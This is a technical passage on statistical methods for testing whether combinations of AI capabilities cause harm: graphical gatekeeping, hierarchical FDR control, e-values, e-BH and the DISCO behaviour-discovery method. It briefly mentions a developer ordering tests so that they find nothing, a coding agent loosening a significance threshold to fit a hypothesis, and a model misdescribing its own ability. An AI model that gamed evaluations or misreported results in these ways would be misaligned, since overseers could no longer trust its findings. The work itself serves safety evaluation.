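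*Gatekeeping* puts the hypotheses into groups instead of a single sequence. With a serial gate, every test in a group must pass before the next group can be tested. With a parallel gate, one pass is enough, so the tests in the group have to share the error budget. In the data-theft tree, a parallel gate would allow the triple to be tested after either pair passed.

Gate placement affects power. Anderson and Magruder (2022), in *Highly Powered Analysis Plans*, recommend a tree of gates that directs the error budget towards the tests with the most power. They reanalysed a community development study and a health insurance experiment, and report substantial power gains in both. The reanalysis also changed the development study's conclusions. Their plans combined related outcomes into better indices as well, so the gates account for only part of the gain.

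### Passing the budget along arrows

In 2009 Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch published a graphical method that covers fixed sequences, many kinds of gates and the Holm method. The evaluator draws the hypotheses as points connected by arrows:

1. Give each hypothesis a starting share of the error budget, which can be zero. The shares add up to 0.05.
2. Label each arrow with the fraction of its hypothesis's budget that will move along it after a rejection. The fractions leaving a hypothesis add up to at most one.
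3. Reject any hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its current budget.
4. Remove it, pass its budget along its arrows, reconnect the remaining arrows, and return to step 3.

In the example, the data-theft family starts with a budget of 0.03 and the oversight pair with 0.02. The family passes half its budget to each of its two pairs. Each of those pairs passes half to the other and half to the triple. The triple passes everything to the oversight pair, which passes everything to the family. The p-values are 0.004 for the family, 0.006 for the phishing pair, 0.020 for the tampering pair, 0.018 for the triple and 0.035 for the oversight pair.

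| After rejecting | Family | Phishing pair | Tampering pair | Triple | Oversight pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Family | – | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Phishing pair | – | – | 0.0225 | 0.0075 | 0.02 |
| Tampering pair | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Triple | – | – | – | – | 0.05 |

All five hypotheses are discoveries. The tampering pair would have failed at its original level of 0.015 and passed only because the phishing pair passed. Bonferroni and Holm would each have found only the family and the phishing pair. But if the family's p-value had been 0.04, its gate would have stayed closed and the graph would have produced no discoveries.

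The reconnecting in step 4 follows a formula, which Le, Yi and He (2026), in *graphMTP*, set out in a paper on software for the method. Write g(i,j) for the fraction that hypothesis i passes to j. After the rejection of r, the new fraction is

[g(i,j) + g(i,r) × g(r,j)] / [1 − g(i,r) × g(r,i)]

or zero if the denominator is zero. When the phishing pair leaves the graph, the arrow from the tampering pair to the triple becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. That is why the triple receives all of the tampering pair's 0.0225.

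The method keeps the chance of making any false discovery at or below 5%. Until the first false discovery, every true null is still in the graph. A hypothesis's budget never shrinks when others are removed, so up to that point no true null can have a larger budget than it would have if all the real interactions had been removed. These upper limits sum to at most 0.05, so the chance of rejecting any true null is also at most 0.05.

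This argument works for any dependence between the tests. A graph can therefore mix pairs and triples, which could break the weighted Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee.

In a large search, the arrows matter only if they direct the budget to a few pairs. Suppose a flagged pair in the running example passes, which frees its budget of 0.000813. Splitting that budget equally among the other 434 pairs would raise an unflagged pair's threshold by about 2%. Giving all of it to one other flagged pair would double that pair's threshold.

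### False discovery rates on trees and graphs

Evaluators who can tolerate a few false discoveries can use hierarchical versions of Benjamini-Hochberg. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) proposed one called *TreeBH*. The evaluator applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the families, then to the pairs within each family that passed, and so on down the tree. At each step down, the evaluator multiplies the ceiling on the false discovery rate by the share of hypotheses that passed in the group above.

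Suppose the 20 flagged pairs belong to four threat families of five pairs each, and two families pass at a ceiling of 5%. The ceiling inside those two families is then 2.5%, and the first threshold for a pair is 0.005. At that threshold, a test with 200 runs per arm has about 56% power to detect a 10-point interaction, compared with 47% under Bonferroni over all 20 pairs. The gain applies only to pairs whose family has passed, and both power figures exclude the 415 unanticipated pairs. If two of the five pairs in a family then pass, the ceiling for any triples below them is 1%.

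TreeBH limits a separate error rate at each level of the tree. At the level of pairs, that rate is the expected average share of false discoveries across the families that passed. Bogomolov and colleagues proved that the limits hold under certain assumptions about dependence, and provided a modified version that works under any dependence.

The choice of error rate matters because evaluators may report only their most specific findings. Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*, distinguished the false discovery rate over the whole tree, at one level, and among *outer nodes*, the discoveries with no further discovery below them. Controlling one of these rates does not control the others. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) gives an example in which one in six of all discoveries is false, but one in three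 of the outer nodes is. An evaluator who plans to publish a list of specific pairs and triples should therefore control the rate for that list. Yekutieli's method does this on trees, though it relies on strong independence assumptions.

In a tree, each hypothesis can sit below only one other. The triple in the example sits below two pairs, so the evaluator needs a method for more general graphs. Ramdas, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *DAGGER*, provide one for any graph whose arrows never form a loop. It tests a hypothesis only after everything directly above it has passed, at the threshold

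0.05 × (ℓ/L) × (m + r + R − 1)/m

Here L is the number of hypotheses with nothing below them, and ℓ is the share of L that lies at or below the hypothesis under test. m counts all the hypotheses at or below that hypothesis. These counts split a hypothesis with several parents equally between its parents. R is the number of discoveries at earlier levels, and r is the number at the current level, which the evaluator makes as large as the p-values allow.

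In the example, the triple and the oversight pair have nothing below them, so L = 2. With the p-values above, the other four hypotheses all pass before the evaluator reaches the triple, so the triple's threshold is 0.05 × 1/2 × 5 = 0.125. That is very lenient, but if the triple is a true null, it will pass at most 12.5% of the time. It would then be one of five discoveries, so it adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the false discovery rate. A reader should still be wary of a triple that passed with a p-value of 0.1.

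This form of DAGGER requires independent or positively dependent p-values. Because pairs and triples are negatively correlated, the evaluator would need the stricter version for arbitrary dependence. With the correction that Ramdas and colleagues suggest, the oversight and tampering pairs both narrowly fail, so the evaluator never tests the triple and only two discoveries remain. The graphical method yielded five discoveries from the same p-values, with a stronger guarantee, although DAGGER could do better with other p-values.

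The stricter version sometimes yields only slightly fewer discoveries. On a leukaemia dataset with 307 hypotheses about groups of genes and a false discovery limit of 0.1%, Ramdas and colleagues made 195 discoveries with the ordinary version and 177 with the stricter one.

### What registration adds

All these guarantees assume that the evaluator fixed the gates, arrows and order before seeing any results. Outsiders can't verify this from the final report alone. The evaluator can *register* the plan by depositing a dated copy that nobody can quietly change.

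For capability combinations, the plan should also specify the baseline for "no interaction", the experimental arms, the number of runs and the stopping rule. Making any of these choices after seeing results can produce false discoveries. For instance, an evaluator who tests a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level halfway through the runs, and again at the end if the first result was not significant, has about an 8% chance of a false discovery.

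Drug regulators have long worked with such plans. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that companies specify every primary and secondary outcome and its analysis in advance, and not change the plan after learning which patients received which treatment. Primary outcomes can support approval, and secondary ones can show further benefits. Exploratory outcomes need no correction because companies generally don't base conclusions on them. An AI evaluator could likewise use an exploratory category for combinations that look interesting but weren't in the plan.

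A drug company benefits from discoveries, and the FDA wants to prevent false claims that a drug works. An AI developer testing for dangerous interactions, however, may benefit from finding nothing. It could register a fixed sequence that starts with a pair it knows to be harmless. It would then have at most a 5% chance of reaching the second test, even if it followed its plan. Registration therefore can't replace an independent review of the hierarchy.

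*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) formally studies this kind of relationship, in which one party analyses the data and another makes a decision. In capability testing, these might be a developer and a regulator. The regulator would want a say in the order of the tests and the number of runs, since both affect how likely the evaluation is to find a real danger.

Software can help with the record-keeping. The program by Le and colleagues locks the schedule of interim looks and stores the threshold, p-value and decision for each test, including tests repeated after a budget increase. An outside reviewer could replay the analysis from the saved file. For AI evaluations, a registered hierarchy would include the order of the tests and the budget for each, in addition to what the *Evaluation Cards* template already covers.

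### The heredity rule

The *heredity rule* allows a pair to be tested only if both members (the strong version) or at least one (the weak version) already have an effect on their own. Ramdas and colleagues suggest something close to the weak version for factorial experiments, which, like the four-arm test, vary several factors at once. They would test joint effects only for pairs or triples in which at least one member had a significant effect.

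One argument for the rule is that many interactions strengthen an existing effect. Suppose harm occurs in 1% of runs with neither capability, and one capability doubles that rate while the other triples it. If these effects multiply, the rate with both capabilities is 6%, an interaction of 2 percentage points on the additive scale. Each capability also has an effect alone, so the rule would allow the pair to be tested if the single-capability tests had enough power to detect those effects.

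The rule also greatly reduces the testing required. Suppose 6 of the 30 capabilities in the running example have effects on their own and the evaluator identifies them correctly. The last column gives the power to detect a 10-point interaction in a pair that passes the gate, with 200 runs per arm.

| Rule | Pairs tested | Arms | Bonferroni threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 435 | 466 | 0.000115 | 17% |
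| Weak heredity | 159 | 190 | 0.000314 | 24% |
| Strong heredity | 15 | 46 | 0.0033 | 50% |

These savings are worthless if the gate prevents the dangerous pair from being tested, which would usually happen with a pair like the average one in the study by Xie and colleagues. The strong rule would never allow a test of such a pair, because the lookup skill caused no harm alone. With 200 runs per arm and a threshold of 0.05, the weak rule would allow the test only about 15% of the time, despite an interaction of 32 percentage points.

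The study's strict scoring may exaggerate the contrast, but threat models often describe harms like this, in which each step depends on the others. If safe sets never cause harm, neither member of a minimal unsafe pair, in Spera's sense, has an effect alone, so either version of the heredity rule would exclude every such pair.

Unlike the heredity rule, the gate from a family to its pairs rests on logic. If a pair has a harmful interaction, the family's null hypothesis must be false. The evaluator can still miss the pair if the family test lacks power or if effects cancel, but doesn't have to assume anything about how capabilities cause harm. The heredity rule makes an empirical assumption that may be wrong, and the evaluator can't learn this from the results without testing the excluded pairs. The limit on false discoveries holds even if the assumption is wrong, and DAGGER's guarantee, for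 example, doesn't depend on it. But the simulations on gene data by Ramdas and colleagues made every parent of a real effect real as well, so they don't measure power when heredity fails.

Chance errors add to the problem because, if the arms are equally noisy, the estimated effect of a capability on its own has a correlation of −0.71 with the estimated interaction of a pair that contains it. If a single-capability arm has unusually many harmful runs by chance, the gate is more likely to open, but the estimated interaction is smaller. This makes false discoveries rarer but also makes real interactions harder to find.

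Gates between pairs and triples can fail in the same way. In the data-theft example, if the triple interacts but no pair does, the triple receives a budget only after a false discovery in one of the pairs. The evaluator could add a direct arrow from the family to the triple, so that the family gives 40% of its budget to each pair and 20% to the triple. The triple would start with 0.006 as soon as the family passed. But with the original p-values, the tampering pair's budget of 0.018 would be slightly too small for a discovery, the triple's budget of 0.012 would also be too small, and the total number of discoveries would fall from five to two.

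### Exploring with some runs and confirming with others

Registered hierarchies contain only the hypotheses somebody thought of beforehand. In an earlier paper, the economists Anderson and Magruder proposed a hybrid plan that leaves room for others. Researchers register their most promising hypotheses, search for more in one part of the data, and test what they find on the rest. The search can be as informal as they like, because the data used for confirmation had no influence on it. (The ATLAS particle-physics experiment has used a similar two-stage search.)

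Splitting a fixed dataset can reduce power. Suppose the evaluator in the running example registers the 20 flagged pairs and tests them on all 200 runs per arm with their usual weighted Bonferroni thresholds. For the other 415 pairs, the evaluator uses half the runs to pick those with p-values of 0.05 or lower, about 22 pairs. These pairs then share the error budget for all 415 in a test on the other half. The power for an unflagged pair falls from 15% to about 9% because each stage has only 100 runs per arm.

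Unlike most economists, AI evaluators can often generate more data after the exploratory stage. They can use the remaining runs to test only the 20 registered pairs and the 22 or so selected in the search. The table compares the designs at the same total of 93,200 runs, again for an interaction of 10 percentage points.

| Design | Power if flagged | Power if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, 200 runs per arm | 33% | 15% |
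| Same runs, split in half for unflagged pairs | 33% | 9% |
| Explore with 100 runs per arm, then confirm with new runs | 96% | 60% |

In the last design, the flagged pairs go straight to the confirmation stage, which has about 670 runs in each of up to 73 arms. Nearly all the gain comes from concentrating runs on fewer pairs. The chance of even one false discovery is still at most 5%, as long as the confirmation stage doesn't reuse the exploratory runs.

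An evaluator who controls both parts of the data could look at the second part too early. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne) suggests that researchers send their data to an independent third party, who splits it at random and returns only the part for exploration. In the paper's simulations, this significantly reduced false positives and left adequate statistical power. For AI systems, the third party could instead hold back a set of tasks. Rerunning the exploratory tasks wouldn't be enough to confirm an interaction, because one that depends on a quirk of those tasks would probably appear again.

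## Testing combinations proposed during the evaluation

An evaluator may also get the idea for a combination from the results themselves. Suppose an evaluator reading transcripts of harmful runs notices that the system often used calendar access together with voice imitation, a pair that no threat model names. This pair should be tested on new runs alone, because it was chosen for how it looked in the old ones. If the evaluator has in effect compared 20 independent pairs and picked the worst-looking one, and none of them interacts, the chosen pair will have a p-value of 0.05 or lower in the old runs about 64% of the time. Pooling the old runs with an equal number of new ones reduces this to about 34%, and using only new runs reduces it to the intended 5%.

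A Bonferroni correction can't fix the first test, because nobody knows how many patterns the reader would have noticed if the results had been different. AI agents make the problem worse because they can propose and test many ideas quickly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration doesn't protect research that uses language models, since a researcher can run a released model, look at the result and revise the analysis as often as they like. It proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet.

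Agents may also adjust their conclusions to fit a hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment in which two coding agents were told to look for the defensible analysis that best fit a hypothesis. Their estimates barely shifted. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, well within the margin of error. But the first agent's verdicts changed, and in one run it loosened the threshold to accommodate a p-value of 0.10.

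Holding back some runs for confirmation solves the problem for one round of proposals, but an agent that repeatedly proposes and tests combinations needs a measure of evidence that can accumulate over many rounds.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains it as the result of a bet. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true. The e-value is the money the evaluator has after the runs. Ending with $50 is evidence against the null hypothesis, because this would rarely happen if the null hypothesis were true.

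An ordinary test at the 0.05 level is an all-or-nothing bet that pays $20 if the p-value is 0.05 or lower and nothing otherwise. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) recommends bets with graduated payoffs, which measure the strength of the evidence. The evaluator has to choose the bet before seeing the data. Treating a p-value of 0.01 as a $100 win would amount to choosing the bet afterward, and the average of such winnings is infinite even when the null hypothesis is true.

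A p-value can still be converted into an e-value by a formula chosen in advance, such as

e = 1 / (2√p)

With this formula, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50, 0.01 becomes 5, and 1 becomes 0.5.

The evaluator can multiply the e-values from successive batches of runs, since the winnings from one bet become the stake for the next. If three batches give p-values of 0.04, 0.3 and 0.002, the e-values are 2.5, 0.91 and 11.2, and their product is about 25. The evaluator can also decide after each batch whether to run another. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

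Multiplying e-values across batches is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, each batch's e-value would average at most one regardless of earlier results. A pair that someone proposes after seeing results therefore starts with an e-value of 1, and only runs made after the proposal count. Every batch needs new runs in all four arms, including the arm with neither capability.

### The e-BH procedure

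Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result *e-BH*. With K combinations and a ceiling of q on the false discovery rate, it has three steps:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the last rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(k × q).
3. Reject the null hypothesis at that rank and at every earlier one.

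For five combinations and q = 0.05, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20. The evaluator can use threat models to set weights that average one, but multiplies e-values by these weights instead of dividing p-values by them. In this invented example, the threat models flag only combination C.

| Combination | e-value | Threshold at its rank | Weight | Weighted e-value | Threshold at its new rank |
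|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 100 | 0.75 | 90 | 100 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 0.75 | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| C (flagged) | 30 | 33.3 | 2 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 18 | 25 | 0.75 | 13.5 | 25 |
| E | 0.6 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 20 |

The procedure discovers A and B without weights, and A, B and C with them. With weights, A misses its threshold but is still discovered because B, two ranks lower, passes. If the threat models had flagged E instead, no weighted e-value would have reached its threshold and the procedure would have discovered nothing.

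The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose e-BH makes R discoveries without weights. Each has an e-value e of at least K/(q × R), so 1/R is at most q × e/K. Each false discovery adds 1/R, and so at most q × e/K, to the share of discoveries that are false. The e-value of a true null hypothesis averages at most one, so each true null adds at most q/K to the false discovery rate, and together they add at most q. With weights, each true null adds at most its weight times q/K, and the total is still at most q.

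The proof adds up averages, so it holds however the e-values depend on each other. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg lacks this property. Small errors also weaken e-BH's guarantee only slightly. If a flawed model makes the e-values of true nulls average 1.1 instead of 1, the false discovery rate is at most 1.1 times the ceiling.

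The evaluator can drop combinations for any reason, even after seeing their e-values, and run e-BH on the rest. The guarantee still holds as long as K includes the dropped combinations.

### The cost in power

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its ceiling, so e-BH misses real effects that a less cautious procedure would find. Wang and Ramdas reduce this loss by *boosting*, which multiplies each e-value by a factor calculated from its distribution under the null hypothesis. The factor can be larger if the e-values are positively dependent.

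The next table applies this to the running example of 435 pairs, assuming an interaction of 10 percentage points and 200 runs per arm. The e-value comes from a bet designed for an effect of three standard errors, and Wang and Ramdas calculated both boosts for this bet. The power is calculated for a pair that has to pass as the only discovery.

| Method | Power |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg with p-values | 17% |
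| e-BH without boosting | 3.6% |
| e-BH, boosted by 1.37 (any dependence) | 4.5% |
| e-BH, boosted by 7.88 (positive dependence) | 13% |

Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, so e-values offer little to an evaluator who tests a fixed list once. The e-values here lose power because they have to remain valid under weaker assumptions, not because of the e-BH rule. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) points out that the Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli procedures are both special cases of that rule.

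In return, the evaluator can choose which combinations to test, and when. The online version of e-BH, from *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, gives each place in the queue a preset share of the total weight, and the shares add up to at most one. The evaluator can leave some places blank for combinations that nobody has thought of yet. If a blank place has a share of 0.5%, a combination proposed later needs an e-value of 1/(0.05 × 0.005), or 4,000, to be the first discovery, and 2,000 to be one of two discoveries.

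Unlike alpha-investing, this version treats only discoveries as final. A pair that narrowly fails can still pass if later discoveries lower its threshold enough. The guarantee also holds if the evaluator decides when to stop after seeing the results.

### How DISCO searches

Google DeepMind researchers have applied these ideas to AI systems. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task called *behavior discovery*, in which an AI agent sends a limited number of queries to a target model and returns a list of behaviour patterns. Each pattern has a null hypothesis, such as that the model draws orange cats at least 40% of the time when asked for cats in kitchens. The agent can't just list striking single outputs, because one failure doesn't establish a pattern.

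Their method, *DISCO*, repeats the following steps until the queries run out:

1. An agent chooses a hypothesis it has already tested or proposes a new one.
2. The first time a hypothesis comes up, an agent fixes the statistical test and the baseline rate for it.
3. A separate model call, which sees none of the results, writes new queries.
4. The target model answers, and the test produces a p-value. DISCO converts it to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
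5. If the total reaches an upper cutoff, or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of rounds, DISCO *freezes* it and tests it no further.

At the end, DISCO runs e-BH on all the hypotheses it tested. In the experiments with AI models, the cutoff was 50 and the maximum was three rounds. The agents also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99.

DISCO's main innovation is to set K in the e-BH rule to the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested, whereas ordinary e-BH needs a maximum fixed in advance. Suppose an agent can test up to 30 hypotheses but tests only 20, and five of them have e-values of 50. With a 10% ceiling on the false discovery rate, five discoveries require e-values of at least 60 if K is 30, so all five fail. Setting K to 20 lowers the requirement to 40, and all five pass.

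Using the actual number of hypotheses tested, K, is risky because it can depend on the results. An agent might stop proposing hypotheses whenever an early one looks promising. K would then be small just when a true null looked promising by chance, and the e-BH proof would no longer work. DISCO limits this through *binning*, in which the agent that chooses hypotheses sees only whether each total is low, medium or above the cutoff, and never sees the target model's answers. Given the bins, the exact size of a total can't influence how many hypotheses the agent tests.

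The first of DISCO's two guarantees is available before the search starts:

FDR ≤ q × S + M × h

Here M is the maximum number of hypotheses, h is the chance that a true null reaches the cutoff, and S is the highest average total, over the permitted numbers of rounds, for true nulls that have stayed below the cutoff. With q = 0.05, M = 30 and a cutoff of 200, one setting in the paper has S = 1.00 and h = 0.00006, so the limit is 5.2%. With a cutoff of 50 and a more aggressive bet, S is 0.75 and h is 0.0026, and the limit rises to about 12%. The evaluator can lower q to compensate if M × h is far enough below the desired limit.

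The second guarantee uses the number of hypotheses and rounds in the finished search. It is often tighter, but it holds only if no true null has reached the cutoff. The experiments used this version with a 10% ceiling on the false discovery rate, and the upper limit on the chance that a true null had reached the cutoff averaged about 3%. If those cases are counted as complete failures, the overall false discovery rate could be as high as about 13%.

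### Results on five tasks

Madras and colleagues first tested five existing search methods that rely on an agent's judgement. The simplest prompts the target model to describe its own behaviour. In the most elaborate, an investigator agent keeps a research log and adapts its queries. The false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that were false, ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.95.

Such searches have no known correct answers to check against, so the study estimated these rates by replication. For each discovery, a new agent, told to try to disprove the claim as well as support it, wrote 100 new queries and computed a new p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is above 0.5 about half the time, so the study estimated the false discovery rate by doubling the share of discoveries with new p-values above 0.5. It separately counted a discovery as true if its new p-value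 was 0.05 or lower. Some claims failed badly, including one in which a target model described itself as unreliable at completing dense symmetrical patterns but then completed 99 out of 100 correctly.

Adding e-BH to the existing methods brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target on average. Each agent spent half its queries searching and the other half testing its candidates. With the same total number of queries, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. On the handedness task, the estimated false discovery rate still reached 29% for one method, possibly because some of the agent's hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

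The table gives the average number of true discoveries per search. The last column gives the result for the best of the five older methods on each task after adding e-BH.

| Task | What the agent looked for | DISCO | Similar search, fixed maximum | Best older method with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose recipes are shorter in English than in French | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Hedging | Disputed topics on which the model expresses no doubt | 11.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
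| Cats | Prompts that affect how often cats are orange | 6.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Handedness | Activities that affect how often people are right-handed | 13.2 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Symmetry | Patterns the model can or can't mirror | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or lower on average, far below the 10% ceiling. Hiding the answers from the agent didn't reduce the number of discoveries. In the text tasks, the agent averaged 8.9 true discoveries when it saw only the bins and 5.3 in a variant where it could see everything.

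A simpler rule, which declares a discovery as soon as a total passes 10, found almost as many patterns as DISCO with a similar estimated error rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the error rate will stay under the ceiling. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, its error rate exceeded the ceiling and DISCO's did not. Harmful interactions are probably rare too, so the simulation is the better guide for an evaluator considering the simpler rule.

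In the replication test, the agents that checked the discoveries used the same AI model as the agents that made them, so both could misread a hypothesis or choose unrepresentative queries in the same way. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may not hold for prompts written differently from the agent's.

### Searching for unanticipated interactions

An evaluator could search for capability combinations this way, running fresh tests in all four arms each round. Suppose each round has 50 runs per arm and its e-value is 1/(2√p). If the interaction were 32 percentage points, the average in the skill-pairing study by Xie and colleagues, the e-value would reach the cutoff of 50 in the first round about 80% of the time. If it were 10 points, a typical round would give an e-value of only 1.7, and three such rounds would multiply to about 5.

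Testing thirty proposed pairs for three rounds each would take at most 18,000 runs, compared with 93,200 to test all 435 pairs at 200 runs per arm. The agent could also propose triples, at eight arms each, so the evaluator wouldn't need to search all 4,060. But it can find interactions only in the combinations it proposes. If it picked 30 of the 415 unanticipated pairs at random, it would include any particular pair about 7% of the time. The guarantee limits false discoveries but not how many dangerous combinations the search misses.

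DISCO's guarantees would need adjustment for this use. They require the evaluator to know the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis, but negative interactions count as null here and tend to give p-values close to 1. For such cases, Madras and colleagues offer a weaker limit that adds the number of hypotheses divided by the cutoff to the ceiling. With 30 hypotheses and a cutoff of 50, that adds 60 percentage points. The evaluator could raise the cutoff to 3,000, which adds only one point, or use ordinary e-BH with a fixed maximum. The guarantees also require that the target model's answers not depend on earlier queries, so an agent with persistent memory would need a reset before every run.

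The larger uncertainty is whether an agent would think of the right combinations. All five tasks concerned ordinary behaviour, such as hedging and the content of images, and the agents' instructions described what to look for and often suggested where to look. No task required them to find the equivalent of a danger missing from every threat model. A model that proposes combinations has probably also learned from published threat models, so its ideas may resemble the combinations already flagged.

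The symmetry task was the least familiar in the study, and DISCO had no advantage on it. Madras and colleagues suggest that the models' built-in expectations about behaviour were less useful in such an unusual domain. The query budget may also have contributed, since 400 queries in batches of 50 allowed only eight rounds, compared with 20 or 30 on the other tasks.

The number of true discoveries also depended on which model made the proposals. On the word-count task, DISCO made 7.7 true discoveries with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. Using several models to propose combinations might widen the search, but the counts alone are not enough to tell whether the models found different patterns or mostly the same ones.

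## What the weighting costs for combinations nobody anticipated

An evaluator who follows threat models spends most of the effort on combinations that somebody has already thought of. A dangerous pair that no threat model names can escape the evaluation in four ways:

- *Low weight*: the evaluator tests the pair but holds it to a stricter threshold, as with the 10-to-1 weights in the running example.
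- *Zero weight*: the evaluator runs the arms, but no p-value, however small, can count as a discovery.
- *No test runs*: the evaluator never runs the arm with both capabilities, perhaps because a gate stayed closed or the alpha-wealth ran out.
- *Missing capability*: one member of the pair isn't on the list of 30 capabilities, so the pair isn't among the 435.

If a pair of capabilities was tested but given a low or zero weight, the data still exist and another analyst can reanalyze them. If the pair was never tested, someone has to run new arms. If one of the capabilities was never listed, nobody knows which arms to run. When a list of 30 capabilities omits one, the search misses 30 pairs, and when it omits five, the search misses 160.

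A limit on the false discovery rate doesn't cover any of these cases, because the rate includes only mistakes among the discoveries. An evaluator who runs no tests makes no discoveries and so has a false discovery rate of zero, even if all 435 pairs are dangerous.

### How much a clean result shows

When an evaluation finds nothing, the evidence of safety may be weak or nonexistent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to measure it. After a test finds nothing, the odds that the danger is real change by the factor

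(1 − chance of an alarm if the danger is real) / (1 − chance of an alarm if it is not)

A factor of one means the result carries no information. The table applies this to an unflagged pair that experts give a 0.5% chance of having a 10-point interaction.

| Treatment of the pair | Power | Chance of an interaction after no discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.71, 370 runs per arm | 47% | 0.27% |
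| Weight of 0.71, 200 runs per arm | 15% | 0.43% |
| Zero weight or no runs | 0% | 0.50% |

Even if the evaluator does 370 runs per arm and finds no interactions, they should expect about one real interaction among the 415 unflagged pairs, down from about two before testing.

Reporting an upper limit on the interaction is more informative than reporting "no discovery". If harm occurs in 5% of 200 runs in each of the four arms, the estimated interaction is zero, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 5 percentage points. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. Kaur calculates that a model that causes harm once in every thousand prompts would produce no harmful output in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

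All these figures depend on how often the test would catch a real danger. Kaur recommends measuring this with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. For pairs of capabilities, an evaluator could plant an interaction and count how often the test detects it, perhaps by building two tools that unlock a harmful action only when the system uses both.

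### Gaps in AI test coverage

Nobody has measured how many dangerous combinations existing threat models leave out. Reviews of AI testing do show that evaluators mostly look for what they already expect. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they address:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
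| Known risks with predefined triggers | 170 |
| New forms of risks that researchers already understand | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

The two benchmarks in the last row did reveal unexpected behaviour, including herding among several AI agents, so open-ended testing is possible.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with 13 capabilities that the EU Code of Practice connects with systemic risk. No questions tested three of the capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Only five tested autonomy. Of the 78 possible pairs of capabilities, 33 include at least one of the three untested ones. But the gap in actual evaluations is smaller, because these benchmarks mostly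 test general knowledge, reasoning and bias, and developers have their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

Company policies show a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on whether they commit to looking for new areas of risk before release, for instance through open-ended attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Every company scored 10% or less, but Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on finding new risks after release. The scores cover only written commitments, and companies may do more in practice. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

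Even a capability on the list may get a weak test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that benchmarks may leave out the permissions and combinations of components that determine how a system behaves in use. A pair could therefore pass its four-arm test but interact once the system has better tools.

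### When concentrating the budget pays off

Whether weighting finds more dangerous pairs than equal treatment depends on how many of them the threat models flag. Let q be the share of real interactions that are in flagged pairs. (Earlier formulas used q for the ceiling on the false discovery rate.) The average power is then

q × (power if flagged) + (1 − q) × (power if unflagged)

The following comparison uses weighted Bonferroni and assumes that all real interactions are the same size and would do the same harm if missed. If that size is 3.7 standard errors, as in the earlier calculation, the 10-to-1 weights give 70% power for flagged interactions and 47% for unflagged ones, and they outperform equal weights when q exceeds about 15%.

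An evaluator could also give the whole error budget to the 20 flagged pairs. Each would then have a threshold of 0.0025 and a power of 81%, but no other pair could be discovered. This beats the 10-to-1 weights only if q exceeds about 81% (the match with the power figure is a coincidence). The experts' estimates in the running example put q at about a third, well within the range where the 10-to-1 weights are the best of the three choices.

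These break-even points shift with the size of the interactions.

| True interaction, in standard errors | 10-to-1 weights beat equal weights if q exceeds | Whole budget on flagged pairs beats 10-to-1 weights if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 11% | 53% |
| 3.7 | 15% | 81% |
| 5.0 | 20% | 98% |

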